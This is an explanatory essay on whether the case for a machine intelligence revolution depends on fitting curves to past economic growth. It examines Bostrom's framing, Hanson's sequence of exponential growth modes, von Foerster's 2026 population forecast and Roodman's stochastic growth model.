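# Whether a machine intelligence revolution can be motivated without curve-fitting on past economic growth data

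## What the question asks

A machine intelligence revolution would be a change in the human condition as large as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, caused by machines that match or exceed human intelligence. One familiar argument for expecting such a change starts from economic history. World economic growth has sped up enormously at least twice, so it may do so again, and it is hard to think of anything except machine minds that could drive the next acceleration. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) presented this argument at the start of *Superintelligence*, but wrote that the case for taking the prospect seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises or extrapolations from past economic growth". Curve-fitting means choosing a formula that matches past data and using it to predict the future. Bostrom said there were stronger reasons, which he left for later chapters.

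Whether he was right depends on what those other reasons are. It also depends on how much they have to show.

### The passage and its setting

Bostrom estimates that in early prehistory, humanity's productive capacity took about a million years to grow enough to support one million more people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC, after farming had spread, the same increase took two centuries. In the early 2010s it took ninety minutes. To get the last figure, take a subsistence income of about $400 a year, which comes to $400 million for a million people. Gross world product, the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year, was about $60 trillion and growing at about 4% a year. That adds $2.4 trillion annually, or about $400 million every hour and a half. Bostrom calls the result an order-of-magnitude approximation, and it depends heavily on the measure used. The world's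 actual population took about a week and a half to grow by a million.

Bostrom also cites the economist Robin Hanson, whose estimates of past doubling times imply that another jump as large as the earlier ones would make the world economy double about every two weeks. Bostrom suggests that readers who find the growth charts persuasive may take the further step to machine intelligence, since an economy could hardly double in weeks without minds much faster and more efficient than biological ones. He does not endorse this reasoning, and he says in the chapter's opening paragraph that he places little weight on the pattern.

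The researcher Katja Grace led an online discussion of the book that autumn, *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), and her summary gave the growth material more prominence. She wrote that economic history makes rapid growth caused by AI "more plausible than you might otherwise think". A participant objected that the book's argument depends on growth much less than her summary implied. Grace agreed that Bostrom explicitly treats the economics as peripheral, but still thought economic history was a good source of evidence. Both of them can be right, because Bostrom's sentence is about whether the rest of the case can stand without growth history, which could be decent evidence and still be dispensable.

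### Human-level machines, superintelligence and two kinds of growth

Bostrom, following a set of expert surveys, defines human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace pointed out that the definition leaves out cost, which matters a great deal. Matching a worker at any price would be a scientific landmark, but a machine that did so for the worker's wage would also change the labour market. She noted other ambiguities too. Almost everyone used to work on farms, so by a crude count of jobs replaced, farm machinery reached human level long ago. And if a machine has to match people at every mental skill, the first one to qualify will be far better than people at many of them.

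Superintelligence is any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify because it is clever only at chess. Bostrom's earlier essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?* also excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

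An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in machine intelligence that happens because machines improve the design of machines. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whose 1965 argument Bostrom quotes. Good argued that a machine far surpassing every human at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. He thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Bostrom is more guarded, writing that under some conditions the process might continue long enough to produce an explosion.

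Growth is exponential when its percentage rate stays constant. If output Y grows at rate g, then Y(t) = Y₀e^(gt), and the doubling time is ln 2 / g however rich the economy becomes. Growth is hyperbolic when the percentage rate rises with the size of the thing growing. In the simplest case the rate is proportional to output, so dY/dt = kY² and Y(t) = 1 / (k(T − t)), where T is a fixed date. Output doubles whenever the time left until T halves, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at T.

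The table compares two imaginary economies, each of which takes 20 years over its first doubling.

| Growth in output | Exponential: length of doubling | Exponential: years since start | Hyperbolic: length of doubling | Hyperbolic: years since start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 20 years | 20 | 20 years | 20 |
| 2 to 4 | 20 years | 40 | 10 years | 30 |
| 4 to 8 | 20 years | 60 | 5 years | 35 |
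| 8 to 16 | 20 years | 80 | 2.5 years | 37.5 |
| 16 to 32 | 20 years | 100 | 1.25 years | 38.75 |

The exponential economy takes a century to grow 32-fold, while the hyperbolic one takes under 39 years. In year 40, the hyperbolic formula has no finite value. No real economy can follow it that far, so anyone who fits a hyperbola to past growth should explain when it stops holding.

A growth argument for a machine intelligence revolution requires the growth rate to increase. The economy could jump from one exponential rate to a much higher one, as in Hanson's picture, or the rate could climb along with output, which is roughly what Grace saw in the record of the last few thousand years. Steady exponential growth would not be enough, even though Bostrom calculated that the world would be about 34 times richer by 2100 if it kept up the pace of the previous fifty years.

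### Five things the claim could mean

"Motivating" a machine intelligence revolution could mean showing that it is possible, that it is likely enough to act on, that it is near, that it would be fast, or that it would have a large economic effect. People often treat these claims as one, but evidence for one can be useless for another.

The least demanding version of the question is whether machine intelligence is possible. The human brain is a physical system with general intelligence, and Bostrom thinks that having it as a template strongly supports the view that machine intelligence is ultimately feasible. He adds that this doesn't show when it will arrive, because nobody can predict how fast brain science will make discoveries.

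The higher the stakes, the lower the probability needed to justify action. Bostrom thinks an intelligence explosion could end in human extinction, and that the prospect would merit the utmost seriousness even if its probability were known to be moderately small. On that view, a case for action can succeed even if the revolution is less likely than not.

Bostrom commits to very little about how soon human-level machines will arrive. In the preface, he says the book does not argue that a big breakthrough is close, and he considers it "somewhat likely" that such machines will arrive sometime this century. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article he wrote for The Conversation the same year, he complained that some reviewers had credited him with strong opinions about timing. He thought human-level machines were very likely if scientific progress continued, but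 that they might come much sooner than 2050 or very much later.

The speed of the transition from the first human-level machine to superintelligence is another separate question. Bostrom calls the transition slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes, hours or days. Someone could believe that human-level machines are very far off and also that superintelligence will follow them within a week. Growth history counts against a moderate or fast transition, since the Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. Bostrom therefore puts the historical base rate for such a transition at zero. He still expects an explosive one, and his reasons concern how hard it is to improve a machine that has already reached human level.

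The economic claim is about output and is separate from the question of speed. A single laboratory could have a superintelligent machine for some time before it had a noticeable effect on gross world product. Cheap machines that fell short of superintelligence could also raise output a great deal if they spread through the whole labour market. Bostrom lists the share of the world economy that takes part as a question related to timing and steepness but distinct from both. Growth above 30% a year, at which output doubles in less than three years, is called explosive growth. Past output data bear most directly on the economic claim and don't help decide whether a machine can think.

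Bostrom's sentence about curve-fitting concerns only a modest part of this, the case for "taking seriously" the prospect. In the preface, he names the view he wants to overturn, a "null hypothesis" that people can safely or reasonably ignore superintelligence for the time being. At a minimum, he thinks the expert surveys he cites suggest that the topic is "worth a closer look". Brundage (2015) read the book the same way in a review, *Taking superintelligence seriously*. He wrote that newspaper critics who pointed to the limits of existing AI had missed the argument, since the problem of keeping such machines safe could justify research now even if the machines were decades away. He thought the book demolished the null hypothesis but did not settle whether a rapid intelligence explosion would happen, and he cited Hanson, Grace and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as doubters on different grounds.

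Because the sentence claims little, it is much easier to defend without growth data. But the book as a whole claims more, especially about speed, and arguments strong enough to reject the null hypothesis may not be strong enough to support those further claims.

### Three kinds of argument

Some arguments for a machine intelligence revolution rely on a trend fitted to past economic output. Examples include Hanson's sequence of growth rates and any hyperbola fitted to estimates of gross world product.

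Other arguments fit a trend to data about AI or the computers that run it. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, for example, uses a version of Moore's law in which processor speed doubles every eighteen months, and notes that the newest data points suggested a doubling time as short as twelve. The forecast is sensitive to the fit. The increase over ten years is a thousandfold if the doubling time is twelve months, about a hundredfold if it is eighteen, and about thirtyfold at the rate Bostrom used for commodity computers in 2014, a tenfold gain every 6.7 years. Such trends can also underestimate progress. Bostrom observed that programs playing the board game Go had been improving by about one dan, or grade, a year, and that at this pace they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in 2016.

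A third group of arguments relies on facts about the world but does not extrapolate from a series of past values. Good's argument, for example, reasons from what designing machines involves to what a good enough designer could do. Another appears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay with the same title as his later book. Humans dominate the planet because of their brains, and every invention and theory has depended on human intellect, so brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If so, machines that added brain power would loosen that limit.

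An argument can also reach a conclusion about economic growth without using growth data as a premise. A participant in Grace's reading group gave three separate arguments for explosive growth: automating the process of automation seems like it should produce it, many simple models in growth theory predict it, and a straightforward extrapolation of the historical record suggests it for this century. Only the third relies on fitting a curve to past output. The participant found the three compelling together. Another reader accepted the conclusion but thought the automation argument was much better than the other two.

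Growth theory is hard to classify. Its models are equations for how output depends on labour, capital and ideas, and economists can use them to work out what follows if machines supply the labour, without fitting a curve to past growth. But they choose the form of the equations, and the numbers in them, partly by checking them against past growth. Excluding growth history can weaken the numerical estimates in such an argument more than its logic.

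Bostrom's wording can be read in two ways. If "from past economic growth" applies to both "curve-fitting exercises" and "extrapolations", he sets aside only trends fitted to economic output. If it applies only to "extrapolations", he sets aside curve-fitting of every kind, including on data about chips and AI systems. The first reading is more likely, because the sentences just before this wording are about growth charts, and because Bostrom uses a fitted computing trend in the next chapter to argue that even a century of Moore's law would not make it feasible to simulate, by brute force, the evolution that produced human intelligence. On this reading, the question excludes only arguments from economic output.

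The stricter reading, which rules out every fitted trend, still has some merit. A curve fitted to computing data has the same basic weakness as one fitted to output data, because past values do not guarantee that the formula will continue to hold. The main drawback of this reading is that it makes it hard to estimate when the revolution will arrive. Such an estimate requires a rate of progress, and without fitted trends, the claim that the revolution is near has little support except expert judgement.

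## The argument from successive growth modes

The growth figures that Bostrom borrowed from Robin Hanson come from a model in which the world economy has had only a few growth modes, each a period of growth at one characteristic exponential rate. In the working paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised through 2000), Hanson fitted the model to two million years of estimated output and then asked what another jump between growth modes would look like.

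### Fitting the modes

Direct estimates of world output went back only a century or two, so Hanson used a longer series that the economic historian Brad DeLong had built from population figures. Most people in the past lived near subsistence, so total output rose and fell roughly with population. Hanson kept DeLong's figures from 10,000 BC onwards. For earlier dates, he replaced three forty-year-old guesses with two newer estimates of about ten thousand people two million years ago (based on genetic evidence) and about half a million around 750,000 BC. That gave him 54 data points, most of them from the last few thousand years.

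The recent end of the series also has a problem. DeLong (1998) estimated that about three quarters of world spending went on goods that did not exist in 1800, and he multiplied output per head since then by an extra factor of four to allow for this. He called the choice somewhat arbitrary and also published figures without the adjustment. Hanson used the adjusted series.

Hanson's first fit treats world output as a plain sum of exponentials with different growth rates. A fast-growing term can be too small to notice for a long time and then overtake the others. With four terms, the fit had an average error of 1.8%. The best simple hyperbola, a crude version of the rival view that growth has accelerated continuously, had an average error of 10% and reached infinite output in 2004.

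One of the four terms has no obvious meaning. It doubles every 58 years and dominates from 1730 to 1903, and Hanson suspected that it was there only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt. So he tried a second version, which combines the modes with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes, and the number a determines how sharply growth changes from one mode to the other. If a is 1, the formula is the plain sum. If a is very large, the total is close to the output of the larger mode, and the switch is sudden. If a is close to zero, the growth rate moves slowly from the old value to the new one. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and at 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He takes the high value as a sign that farming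 replaced hunting, since the two competed for land and labour. He thinks the low value suggests that farming and industry helped each other, as when better farming freed workers for factories.

| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Starts to dominate | Doubling time, second version | Starts to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
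| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The 6.3 years in the last row is the doubling time of the industrial mode alone; the world economy as a whole has never doubled that fast. In the second version, the economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the weights shift slowly. In 2020, when the fitted industrial term draws level with the farming term, each rate has a weight of one half. Farming adds almost nothing to the average, so the economy should double in about twice 6.3 years. The programmer Hal Finney (2000), commenting on a draft, doubted that industry could sustain a 6.3-year doubling time and asked how it could still be smaller than agriculture. Hanson accepts that the labels do not work literally, since much of the economy outside farming has to count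 as part of the old mode.

The formula also implies that growth should have sped up a little since the paper appeared, from a doubling time of about 14 years in 2000 to about 12 in 2026. In *AI Risk Again*, a blog post from after the release of ChatGPT, Hanson still put the current doubling time at 15 years and called it relatively steady. The gap is too small to refute the model, but his estimate means slower growth than the formula implies.

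### The two-week extrapolation

The extrapolation itself needs only division. The doubling time fell from 224,000 years under hunting to 909 under farming, a speed-up of about 246-fold, and then to 6.3 under industry, a speed-up of about 144-fold. If the next mode is faster than industry by the first factor, its doubling time is 6.3 years divided by 246, or a little over nine days. With the second factor, it is about sixteen days. Hanson gets a third value, about two weeks, by treating the growth of animal brains as the mode before hunting. The largest brains doubled in size roughly every 34 million years, so hunting was about 150 times faster.

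An economy that doubled every sixteen days would grow about eight-million-fold in a year. In Hanson's illustration, a new growth mode of roughly this speed first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

The same rule would have worked well if applied before the Industrial Revolution. Dividing the farming doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups would have predicted a next doubling time of four to six years, close to the 6.3 years that Hanson later fitted. This is the best evidence for the regularity, but it is weaker than it looks because the 6.3-year figure is extrapolated and one of the earlier speed-ups compares economic growth with growth in brain size.

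Hanson's confidence varied from draft to draft. In the May 2000 draft, he wrote that, given the model's assumptions, it is "hard to escape the conclusion" that a very dramatic change is likely within a century. In the abstract of a later version, which describes the same three modes, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" that a new mode might appear in that time. He also changed the new mode's doubling time from weeks in the May abstract to days in the later one.

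The argument from past growth modes to machine intelligence has three premises: a new growth mode is likely, it would be faster than industry by about as much as earlier modes were faster than their predecessors, and humans are too slow to run an economy growing at that rate. If all three are true, machines must be running that economy.

### Whether another mode is likely

Every transition in the record was to a faster growth mode, but the record contains only two economic transitions, or three if brain growth is counted as a mode. If speed-ups and slow-downs were equally likely, three speed-ups in a row would happen by chance one time in eight.

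The same history also supports very different estimates of the chance of another transition, depending on whether one counts opportunities in years or in doublings of output. Two transitions in two million years imply a chance of one in ten thousand per century. But on Hanson's figures, the three modes together had produced about 26 doublings of output by 2000, or 13 per transition. A century of growth at the recent pace contains five to seven doublings, which puts the chance of a transition in that century at roughly 30 to 40%.

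Choosing between them requires a theory of why modes change. Hanson sketches one. Perhaps a new mode cannot work until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or perhaps people in a larger economy make more attempts to discover one. Both ideas favour counting in doublings. Hanson also found a possible clue to the cause of the last transition. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. He says this coincidence suggests, but only weakly, that a network of specialists who publish their findings made industry different.

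Katja Grace thought the missing cause was a serious gap. In her notes for the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, she wrote that people have proposed many causes for the Industrial Revolution, but that none of them stands out as "'twice in history' level of special". She argued that there is more to learn from than two cases, because there are also plenty of negative ones. Writing, cities, printing and ocean trade, for example, were all large changes, and on Hanson's account none of them began a new mode. An explanation has to show why farming and industry did so when these other changes did not. A size threshold does not explain this, because there is no way to tell where the thresholds are until the economy has crossed them.

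One can accept all this and still give the history some weight. The researcher Tom Davidson does so in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report for the funder Coefficient Giving. He argues that even people who distrust every specific model of why growth changed know that it has become much faster over the course of history, and that without a deeper understanding they should assign some probability to its doing so again. That seems right, and it is reason enough not to dismiss a further speed-up as absurd, but it doesn't yield a specific probability. The argument also rests on ignorance, so it becomes less important as people learn more about the technology that might cause the speed-up.

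Hanson tried to estimate when the next mode would arrive by assuming it would come after industry had multiplied output by as much as an earlier mode did. In the version he prefers, the two earlier economic modes gave dates of 1976 and 1996, both of which had passed when he published them. By 2000, output had doubled more than nine times under industry, compared with 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 under farming. Using brain growth as the comparison gave 2072. Counting instead how often each mode's own term doubles while it dominates gave 2067, 2075 and 2120, and the plain sum of exponentials gave 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162.

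The missed dates do not refute the model, since it does not require every mode to last equally long. The misses may not be robust either, because about two of industry's nine doublings come from DeLong's fourfold adjustment for new goods. Without it, the count in 2000 would have been below those of both earlier modes. But the method gives dates from 1963 to 2162, depending on choices that the data cannot settle, so it provides very little reason to think that a transition is near.

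Hanson has also looked for evidence that he did not use to fit his model. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he admitted that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor" and proposed a check from archaeology. Many scholars had believed in a sudden revolution in human behaviour about 50,000 years ago, which would add a jump that his model lacks. He predicted a smooth acceleration instead, from around 100,000 years ago to the farming world of 5,000 years ago. He cited finds that suggest this, including stone-tipped spears made 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites.

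These finds are evidence against a revolution 50,000 years ago, but weaker evidence that separate modes exist, because continuous acceleration would also produce gradual change. They fit awkwardly with the paper, too. The blog post describes the change to farming as about as smooth as the change to industry, but the paper's fitted values of a make the change to farming sharp and the change to industry very slow.

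### How much faster it would be

The regularity behind the second premise exists only in the three-mode version, where the speedups of 246 and 144 are very close given that the doubling times range over five orders of magnitude. In the plain sum, farming is about 270 times faster than hunting, the unnamed mode is 15 times faster than farming, and industry is only 4 times faster than the unnamed mode. Hanson's estimates of the next doubling time on that version are about 18 days, 5 weeks, 1 year and 4 years. A four-year doubling time means growth of about 19% a year, which would be extraordinary but not explosive.

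The data do little to separate the two versions. They have the same number of free parameters, and the three-mode version reduces the total squared error by only 8.5%. Hanson also refitted both to data up to 1900. The plain sum then predicted that output would grow by a factor of 35 in the twentieth century, and the version that produces the two-week figure predicted 22. The actual factor was 37. However, the second version's estimate of industry's doubling time barely changed with the shorter data, from 6.3 years to 6.4. It got the timing wrong, placing the transition around 2060. Hanson concluded that the model is better at estimating growth rates than dates.

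The projection also depends on the starting point. With the observed doubling time of fifteen years, industry grows about 60 times faster than farming did, and another jump of that size would reduce the doubling time to three months.

Uncertainty about prehistory matters less than the choice of formula, which can move the forecast from weeks to years. The draft that Finney read had a doubling time of 130,000 years for hunting, and new population estimates, based on a handful of uncertain data points, raised it to 224,000. That change only moves the corresponding forecast from sixteen days to nine.

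People who now forecast very fast growth from AI expect doubling times much longer than two weeks. Moll and Imas (2026) collected several such predictions in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested 10 to 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested 30% or more. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised planning for economic doublings in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas translate as 100% a year. Even at 100% a year, the economy would take more than twenty times as long to double as in the slower of Hanson's two economic extrapolations. Moll and Imas think 4 to 5% is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, although they also expect AI capabilities to keep exploding. These forecasts don't show that a two-week doubling time is impossible, but they do suggest that a machine intelligence revolution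 and a jump in growth as large as past ones could each happen without the other.

### From a fast economy to fast minds

The third premise introduces machines. Bostrom supports it by saying that such growth is hard to conceive of without faster minds. This is in tension with what he says a few sentences earlier, where he defends the two-week figure against incredulity by pointing out that people in earlier epochs might have found today's growth just as preposterous. If a failure of imagination is a poor reason to reject the growth rate, it is also a poor reason to rule out every cause except faster minds.

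A better basis for the premise is how long it takes to raise and train a person. Children need many years to grow up, so the human workforce could not expand noticeably during a sixteen-day doubling, and nearly all the growth would have to come from output per person. Retraining would also be too slow, since an employee who took a three-month course would return to an economy about fifty times larger. It is very hard to see how people could make the investment decisions, design the products and manage the firms at that pace, so something else would have to do most of this work.

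Whatever makes such fast growth possible need not be a human-level machine, though. Hanson mentions speculation that mature nanotechnology could allow even faster growth. Factories that could copy themselves would need a great deal of automation, but not obviously a machine able to do most human professions. The premise also becomes much weaker at slower growth rates. It is nearly compelling for a doubling time of two weeks, but at four years, which the plain sum also allows, human managers and workers with better tools might cope. So the third premise depends on the second giving a doubling time of weeks, which it does reliably only if one prefers the three-mode version.

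Machine minds might not produce the two-week doubling time. Hanson pointed to computer hardware as something that could drive the next mode. It had been doubling every one to two years for decades, and he cited predictions that computers would substitute for most human labour from around the mid-2020s. He wrote that formal models of such an economy gave doubling times of "a year or so, or even much less". But he also suggests that a new mode begins as a small sector already growing at the mode's eventual speed. If computing is that sector, its growth before the transition points to a doubling time of a year or more.

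In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson argued that a faster growth mode would be hard to reach because human impatience normally limits growth, since people will save and invest only so much at a given return. A technology could push the economy into a fast mode, in which only the world's existing wealth limits investment, but it would have to raise returns enormously. The question then becomes what a particular technology can do, which cannot be determined from growth charts.

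Readers could also count the same evidence twice. A fourth growth mode is believable partly because people can already imagine machines replacing human labour, and Hanson appeals to that possibility to make his forecast seem less fantastic. Someone persuaded by this who then treats the forecast as independent evidence that such machines are coming is reasoning in a circle.

### What Hanson expects now

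Hanson has kept the model but loosened its predictions. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected the change within a century or so, with a transition of about five years, after which the economy would double every month or faster. *AI Risk Again*, a later post restating his position on the dangers of AI, opens with a forecast that the transition is likely in the next few centuries if past trends continue. It would last roughly a decade, and the economy might then double "every few months or faster".

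Hanson has also come to doubt that past trends will continue. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he described how his default vision of the future had changed from rapid growth to an economic decline lasting several centuries, with a pause in innovation, starting in about 40 years. He expects this because fertility is falling and innovation depends on population size, as he explained in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*. A shrinking population would nearly halt innovation until fertility recovered. He sees only an "off chance" of human-level AI before the decline, but if it arrived, machines could replace the missing people and the economy could keep growing.

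This nearly reverses the original argument, in which readers of the growth charts were supposed to infer from the coming acceleration that machine minds were coming too. Hanson now thinks nobody can count on growth continuing unless cheap human-level machines arrive in time, and he cannot infer from the sequence of growth modes whether they will.

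## The argument from a single accelerating curve

Hanson's model treats the farming and industrial revolutions as jumps between steady growth rates. Other researchers think both were fluctuations along a single curve that has been getting steeper for thousands of years. If they are right, we don't need to ask whether another jump is due, because growth tends to speed up whenever the economy gets bigger. The formula for the curve gives a date by which growth should become enormous.

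The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made a famous forecast of this kind in 1960, about world population. David Roodman, then at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), made a much more careful one about gross world product in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). He posted the paper to a preprint server in May 2026, but its data still end in 2019.

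### Why the formula reaches infinity

Both forecasts rest on the same equation. If y is the size of the population or the economy, its growth rate is

(dy/dt) / y = s·y^B

Here s sets the overall pace, and B determines how strongly the growth rate responds to size. Growth is exponential when B is 0, and setting B to 1 gives the hyperbolic economy in the earlier table. If B is 0.5, y has to quadruple before the growth rate doubles.

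To solve the equation, collect the terms in y on one side and integrate from a starting size y₀:

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

When B is above zero, the right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t = y₀^(−B) / (s·B). The left-hand side is 1 divided by y^B, which reaches zero only if y becomes infinite, so output becomes infinite at that finite date.

When B is below 1, the doubling times shrink more slowly than in the earlier table, but they still add up to a finite total. If the first doubling takes 20 years, y reaches infinity after 40 years when B is 1, 63 years when B is 0.55 and about 300 years when B is 0.1.

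The time left is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. An economy with a B of 1 that is growing at 2% a year has 50 years left.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot argued that in most species, a larger population means more competition for food, which slows growth. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at overcoming natural limits and grow faster. The three fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years. They got a B of about 1.01 and a typical error of about 7%, and the fitted curve reached infinity late in 2026.

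Von Foerster and his coauthors published the result in *Science* under a title giving the date as Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explaining that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gave an error range of five and a half years either way. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention.

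The forecast date has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. The forecast has failed even though its error range runs until 2032, because the formula gave almost 27 billion people for 2020. Shendruk (2026) calculated in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that, under the formula, population should have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025.

Still, the formula did well for about thirty years, longer than most forecasts do. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its projections were relatively accurate through the 1980s and began to falter only around 1993, halfway to the predicted date.

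But the relationship behind the formula had broken down much earlier. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) plots the growth rate against population and finds that the rate rose in proportion until there were about 3 billion people, roughly the population in 1960, and then fell. In a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, Roodman puts the peak at 2.1% a year in 1968. The formula gave only about 1.7% for that year, so population was getting ahead of the curve just as its growth rate began to fall. It stayed ahead for decades. A bibliography kept by the systems scientist Umpleby includes a 1987 item titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Nearly twenty years after the growth rate peaked, anyone checking only the total would have thought the formula still worked.

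Cohen attributes the failure to von Foerster, who "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation, but the paper did discuss smaller families. It said that holding population constant would require roughly halving the birth rate, and it listed heavy taxes on families with more than two children as one proposed way to do this. The world's birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk. Von Foerster and his coauthors expected controlling population to be extraordinarily difficult, but people in much of the world chose smaller families as they became richer.

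### From population to output

The failure of a population forecast leaves open what will happen to output. Fewer children could slow growth in the number of workers, but a richer society can also spend more on education and research. Whether we should expect output to keep accelerating depends on why it accelerated before.

The economist Michael Kremer (1993) proposed a mechanism whose simplest version has three assumptions. First, everyone can use an invention once someone has made it, and more people make more inventions, so technology A grows at a rate g·P, proportional to population P. Second, land is limited, so output is A·P^α, with α below 1. Third, as Malthus argued, population rises until income per person falls to a subsistence level m.

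The last two assumptions give A·P^(α−1) = m, so P is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, at a rate of g·P/(1−α). This is the earlier equation with B equal to 1. In this loop, more people produce more ideas, more ideas produce more food, and more food leads to more people. The loop broke when birth rates fell, because more food no longer led to more people.

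Kremer tested the mechanism on population estimates going back a million years. He asked whether population at one date predicted its growth rate until the next, whereas Von Foerster had fitted a curve to the level of population. Roodman cites two of Kremer's estimates of B, 1.03 and 1.22. Kremer's data before 10,000 BC came from a 1960 article in *Scientific American*, and for most later dates he used a historical atlas of world population.

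Other researchers fitted similar curves to output. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found faster than exponential growth in world GDP over two thousand years. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fitted a simple hyperbola to world GDP from AD 1 to 1973, and the curve accounted for 99.6% of the variation. The same curve gives about $228 trillion for 1986, three times what the world produced in 2019, and infinite output in 1987. The paper offered the curve as a description of the past, not a forecast, but it shows that a curve can closely fit two millennia of data and still fail within the next fourteen years.

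That paper also found that a quadratic hyperbola, in which output rises with the inverse square of the time left, fits GDP particularly well. This curve corresponds to a B of 0.5, which is close to what Roodman later found by a different method.

### Roodman's model

Roodman thought that earlier work had handled chance badly. If a plague kills a third of the population, later growth starts from a lower base, so the shock carries forward and can delay everything that follows. Fitting a smooth curve and treating the gaps as separate errors misses this. He therefore built randomness into the growth process itself:

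dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

The term with s represents the accelerating growth described earlier. The number δ allows for steady losses, such as forgotten knowledge, and dW is a tiny random shock at each instant, with σ setting its size. Roodman chose the form of the random term partly because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that this choice could misstate how random history has been.

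Roodman's preferred data run from 10,000 BC to 2019. He assumed that 4 million people lived on $400 a year each at the start, and gross world product rises from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars. The population figures before 1900 come mostly from the atlas that Kremer used, and the income figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison. Where Maddison gave no figure for income per person, Roodman assumed it had moved with population. He did not use DeLong's extra adjustment for new goods, and he gave the oldest observations about a third the weight of the newest.

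The estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so the growth rate doubles whenever output rises about 3.5-fold. Starting from 2019 output, the median date of the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of about 16 years either way. Under the fitted model, the chance that no explosion ever happens is about 1 in 10^69. This figure assumes the equation is right and will stay right, which is the main thing in doubt.

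The table shows how the estimates change with the data.

| Data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred: from 10,000 BC, one value per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| Early output revised down, by up to 63% | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Early output revised up, by up to 170% | 0.62 | 2043 |
| From a million BC, one value per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From a million BC, yearly values after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
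| Preferred series, but ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| DeLong's series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Large revisions to ancient output barely move the predicted date of the explosion, which is somewhat reassuring, but the recent data matter more. The curve put the explosion 31 years away when fitted to data up to 2000 and 28 years away when fitted to data up to 2019, so the explosion came only three years closer in 19 years.

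This happened because growth has been slower than the equation implies. An economy with a B of 0.55 and 28 years left before the explosion should be growing at about 6.5% a year. But gross world product only doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of about 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate with the same B, and ignoring randomness, moves the explosion to around 2068. The 2047 date therefore depends on growth first catching up with the curve.

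Roodman tested for this kind of problem himself. For each date in the series, he fitted the model only to earlier data, simulated many possible paths forward and checked where actual output fell among them. Output was at the 95th percentile in 1820 and above the 90th in 1870 and 1913. The four most recent observations, from 1990 onwards, were all low. The model therefore forecast too little growth for the nineteenth century and too much for recent decades. If it were correct, the results should have been scattered evenly, without long runs of high or low values. He concluded that the nineteenth century probably broke with the past.

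The model also does poorly on some other series. When Roodman fitted it to world population, the median explosion date moved to 2175. When he fitted it to income per person, for the world or for France as a stand-in for the richest economies, most simulated histories exploded before 6600 BC. Income per person hardly changed for thousands of years and then rose quickly, and an equation with one variable does not easily produce both patterns.

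When fitted to Roodman's longest series, which begins in a million BC, the model implies that a world starting at that date had about a 98% chance of never taking off. Perhaps humanity was very lucky, but Roodman also suggests that the model is substantially incomplete, and that one set of parameters may not be able to describe growth both before and after language evolved. This is one reason he prefers to start in 10,000 BC.

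He does find that the data reject constant exponential growth. But that is a weak alternative, because nobody thinks the economy grew as fast on average in the Stone Age as in the twentieth century.

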